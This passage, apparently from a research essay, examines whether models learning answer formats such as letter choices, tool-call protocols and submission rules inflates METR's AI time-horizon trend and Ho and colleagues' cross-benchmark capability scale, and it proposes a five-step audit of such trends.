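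The trend is faster without the SWAA questions, but it should be slower if learning to answer them had inflated the early rise. This is the best available evidence that multiple-choice skill isn't responsible for the seven-month doubling time. It isn't conclusive, because the test changed both the models and the tasks, and real progress may have sped up enough after 2023 to hide an earlier gain from format. Fitting the models from 2023 onward both with and without SWAA would isolate the effect of the tasks, but that effect would probably be small, since GPT-4 and its successors already score 97% or more on SWAA.

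Success also drops abruptly between SWAA and HCAST, from 95% to 1% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. HCAST tasks are longer, but they also require the model to operate a computer instead of answering a question, so part of the drop could come from the new format. Neither collection has many tasks of around a minute, where the effects of length and format would be easiest to separate.

### What changed in 2026

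In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the new doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is weaker confirmation than it looks because both lines start from the same three points. METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new tasks, partly because they would have needed a substantially different tool-calling setup. Among the other models, the revision lowered the horizons of older ones and raised those of newer ones. The two GPT-4 versions' horizons fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the choice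 of tasks and to random variation.

In early March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made all the fitted curves too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a flatter curve tends to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which steepens the trend. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

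The same analysis shows that failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Because the curve must show near-certain success on very short tasks, a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. If some of those easy failures are badly formatted answers, format mistakes are making the strongest models' 50% horizons look longer than they should.

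Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the times in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

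Equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4 and o1, in 2023 and 2024, which may be one reason the trend looks so steep in those years.

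By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Because people graded that work, a forecaster should fit it separately from program-scored tasks, or the change in grading method will become part of the trend.

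### Tool calls, submissions and mouse clicks

Agent tasks have no lettered options, but an agent still has to follow a protocol. METR's software required davinci-002 to put each command between tags that named the tool. Even after a reminder, the model wrote the tool's name, an arrow and the command, so the software ran nothing. An agent can fail this way even when it knows the right command, just as a model can know the answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to give its letter. Davinci-002 surely couldn't have done most of the tasks anyway, so the protocol hid little ability. But a model that was barely able to complete a task could score zero because of the same error.

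Submission rules matter too. An HCAST attempt ends when the agent submits an answer, and submitting early is one of the few mistakes it can't undo. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted too soon | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
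| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Half of o1's failures came from stopping too soon. Some of these might disappear if the software asked the agent to check its work before submitting. (The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the columns don't compare like with like.)

Computer-use benchmarks have their own format requirement, which is using a mouse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that time horizons on the computer-use tests OSWorld and WebArena are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying text, so clicking is probably not the main problem.

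The human completion times also include time spent dealing with the format. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A task can therefore count as ten minutes long when the work itself takes three. This could help explain why human time predicts AI difficulty so poorly where Fithian's curve is flat.

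METR tries to remove these problems before it tests a model. It uses a small practice set to choose agent software for each new model, and it fixes failures unrelated to ability. This makes each score fairer, but the effort has been uneven. In the original study, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three engineer-weeks of tuning, and the other models received little. If newer models generally get more help, the measured trend will be too steep.

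The nearest thing to a second-format test came when METR moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to one called Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both:

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
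| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

A line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 113 days on Vivaria and 102 on Inspect. Changing platforms can therefore alter the slope by about a tenth, although much of this difference may be chance. METR found statistically significant differences for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, and both did better on Vivaria. This is also a mild test of format effects, because both platforms require tool calls. Switching from letter answers to cloze is a much bigger change for a model.

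Skill with tools is more useful outside the test than skill with multiple-choice letters, so a forecaster shouldn't subtract all of it from the trend. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents in 2024 and 2025 may have given a one-time boost, after which capability growth would slow, but they think it more likely that such training will keep growth faster than it was before 2024.

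### Correcting for lucky guesses

METR's comparison across domains includes multiple-choice benchmarks, on which even a very weak model scores above zero. It therefore adds a chance level c to the curve, for which the standard form is:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

With four options, c is 25%. In this invented example, every question takes people an hour and β is 0.6:

| | Score | Horizon without correction | Horizon with correction |
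|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 38 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Newer model | 85% | 445 minutes | 298 minutes |
| Growth | 45 points | 12-fold | 25-fold |

If the models came out two years apart, correcting for guesses shortens the estimated doubling time from 6.7 months to 5.2. As with raw scores, ignoring guesses makes progress look slower than it was.

Correcting for chance doesn't distinguish a model that scores at chance because it lacks knowledge from one that has the knowledge but can't choose the right label. The corrected horizon falls toward zero in both cases. If a series begins with models that couldn't choose labels, correcting for chance without also checking the format would make an already exaggerated trend steeper.

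METR found broadly similar trends on tests with different answer formats. Time horizons on multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics with written answers, and programming problems all doubled every two to six months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which analyzed a separate benchmark with different kinds of tasks, found a doubling time of about five months. Since only some of these tests use lettered answers, learning to choose a letter can't explain the growth on all of them. The comparison is rough because many of the human times are estimates and the scores come from teams that used different setups.

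### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues take a different approach to saturated benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one, so the fit can place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

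The equation doesn't adjust for the score a model would get by guessing. WinoGrande questions have two options, so a model that guesses on all of them scores about 50%, and that score alone would give it a capability of 0. The lack of adjustment probably makes some of the weakest models look more capable than they are.

Whether a format gain passes into the scale depends on which benchmarks the older and newer models have both taken. Suppose a newer model is 1 unit more capable than an older one and has also learned to answer by letter, which is worth another 0.5 units on letter benchmarks only. If all the benchmarks have the same slope and the fit works like a simple average, the measured gains are:

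| Benchmarks both models took | Benchmarks only the newer model took | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 letter | None | 1.50 |
| 5 letter, 5 written-answer | None | 1.25 |
| 1 letter, 9 written-answer | None | 1.05 |
| 5 written-answer | 5 letter | 1.00 |
| 5 letter | 5 written-answer | 1.50 |

In the fourth row, the fit underestimates the difficulty of the letter benchmarks, and the format gain disappears from the scale. In the last row, half of the benchmarks require written answers, but the two models share only letter benchmarks. The fit therefore counts the whole format gain as capability and overestimates the difficulty of the written-answer benchmarks.

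The real data for early models probably resemble the last row most. Most of the collection's older benchmarks, such as MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA, are multiple choice. Most of its benchmarks that require code, long answers or agentic work appeared in 2024 or 2025, and few people have run them on old models. GSM8K and TriviaQA provide some earlier data on written answers. Mixing many formats also averages out format effects only if models learn the formats at different times. If models get better at giving letters, boxed answers and tool calls all at once, every benchmark score includes part of the same gain.

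The possible error is modest. A format gain equivalent to 2.9 times the training compute, as in the earlier example, would equal 0.18 units of capability. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so 0.18 units is about four months of progress.

Extrapolating the trend can enlarge an error caused by format effects. Extending it to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4. Ho and colleagues convert capability into METR's time horizon with a formula in which each unit multiplies the horizon by 40, and they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). If format had added 0.18 units over two and a half years of data, the yearly trend would be 0.07 units too high. After three years, the capability forecast would be 0.21 units too high. Correcting for this would reduce the projected horizon from 17 weeks to about 8, which is still within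 their interval.

Removing the effect of learning answer formats can also increase the estimated acceleration in progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability trend steepened around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, an acceleration of 1.95 times. If format learning had added 0.05 units a year before that date and nothing after it, the true acceleration would be 2.3 times. A forecast that extends only the later slope would then need no correction. However, the acceleration itself is uncertain, because their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

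### Auditing a trend

Anyone with the underlying scores can test a capability trend for format effects in five steps:

1. Fit the trend again without the oldest models, which are the likeliest to have failed because of the format.
2. Put those models back and remove the multiple-choice items instead, so that the effects of the two changes stay separate.
3. Score a sample of models from every period in a second format. For questions this could be cloze or written answers, and for agents a different tool protocol.
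4. Grade the saved replies from all years with one extractor or one set of scoring rules, and count unreadable replies separately.
5. Compare the slope of each new fit with the original slope.

A slower trend after step 1 or 2 would suggest that format had inflated the original trend, though a real change in the pace of progress could also slow it. Step 3 is more informative because the models and questions stay the same. The confidence interval on METR's original doubling time extends about 19% on either side, so a format effect of 10% would be hard to detect by refitting alone.

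Neither trend has been through the whole procedure:

| Check | METR's time horizon | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest models | Done; the trend becomes faster | Partly; the slope after April 2024 is about twice the slope before it |
| Drop multiple-choice items | Only together with the oldest models | Not among the main results |
| Use a second format | Five models from 2024 and 2025, on two similar platforms | Not among the main results |
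| Score all years in one way | Same scoring rules for each task, but different agent software, and no new runs for the three oldest models | Consistent only for the five benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself |

The capability scale's bigger weakness is its lack of uniform scoring. Most of its scores come from outside sources that used different prompts and setups. When a model has results from several settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. Like the OLMES rule, this choice can switch a series from one format to another partway through. Re-grading would require the models' original replies, which few sources have kept.

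Dropping the multiple-choice benchmarks from the scale would be far easier. Ho and colleagues have published their code, and a fit usually takes a few seconds. The main difficulty is that the oldest models would have few scores left, so the corrected trend might have to start later. For the time horizon, the most useful missing check is a cloze test of GPT-2 on the SWAA questions that have answer options. It would show whether the first point on the line reflects GPT-2's capability or the format METR used for the questions.
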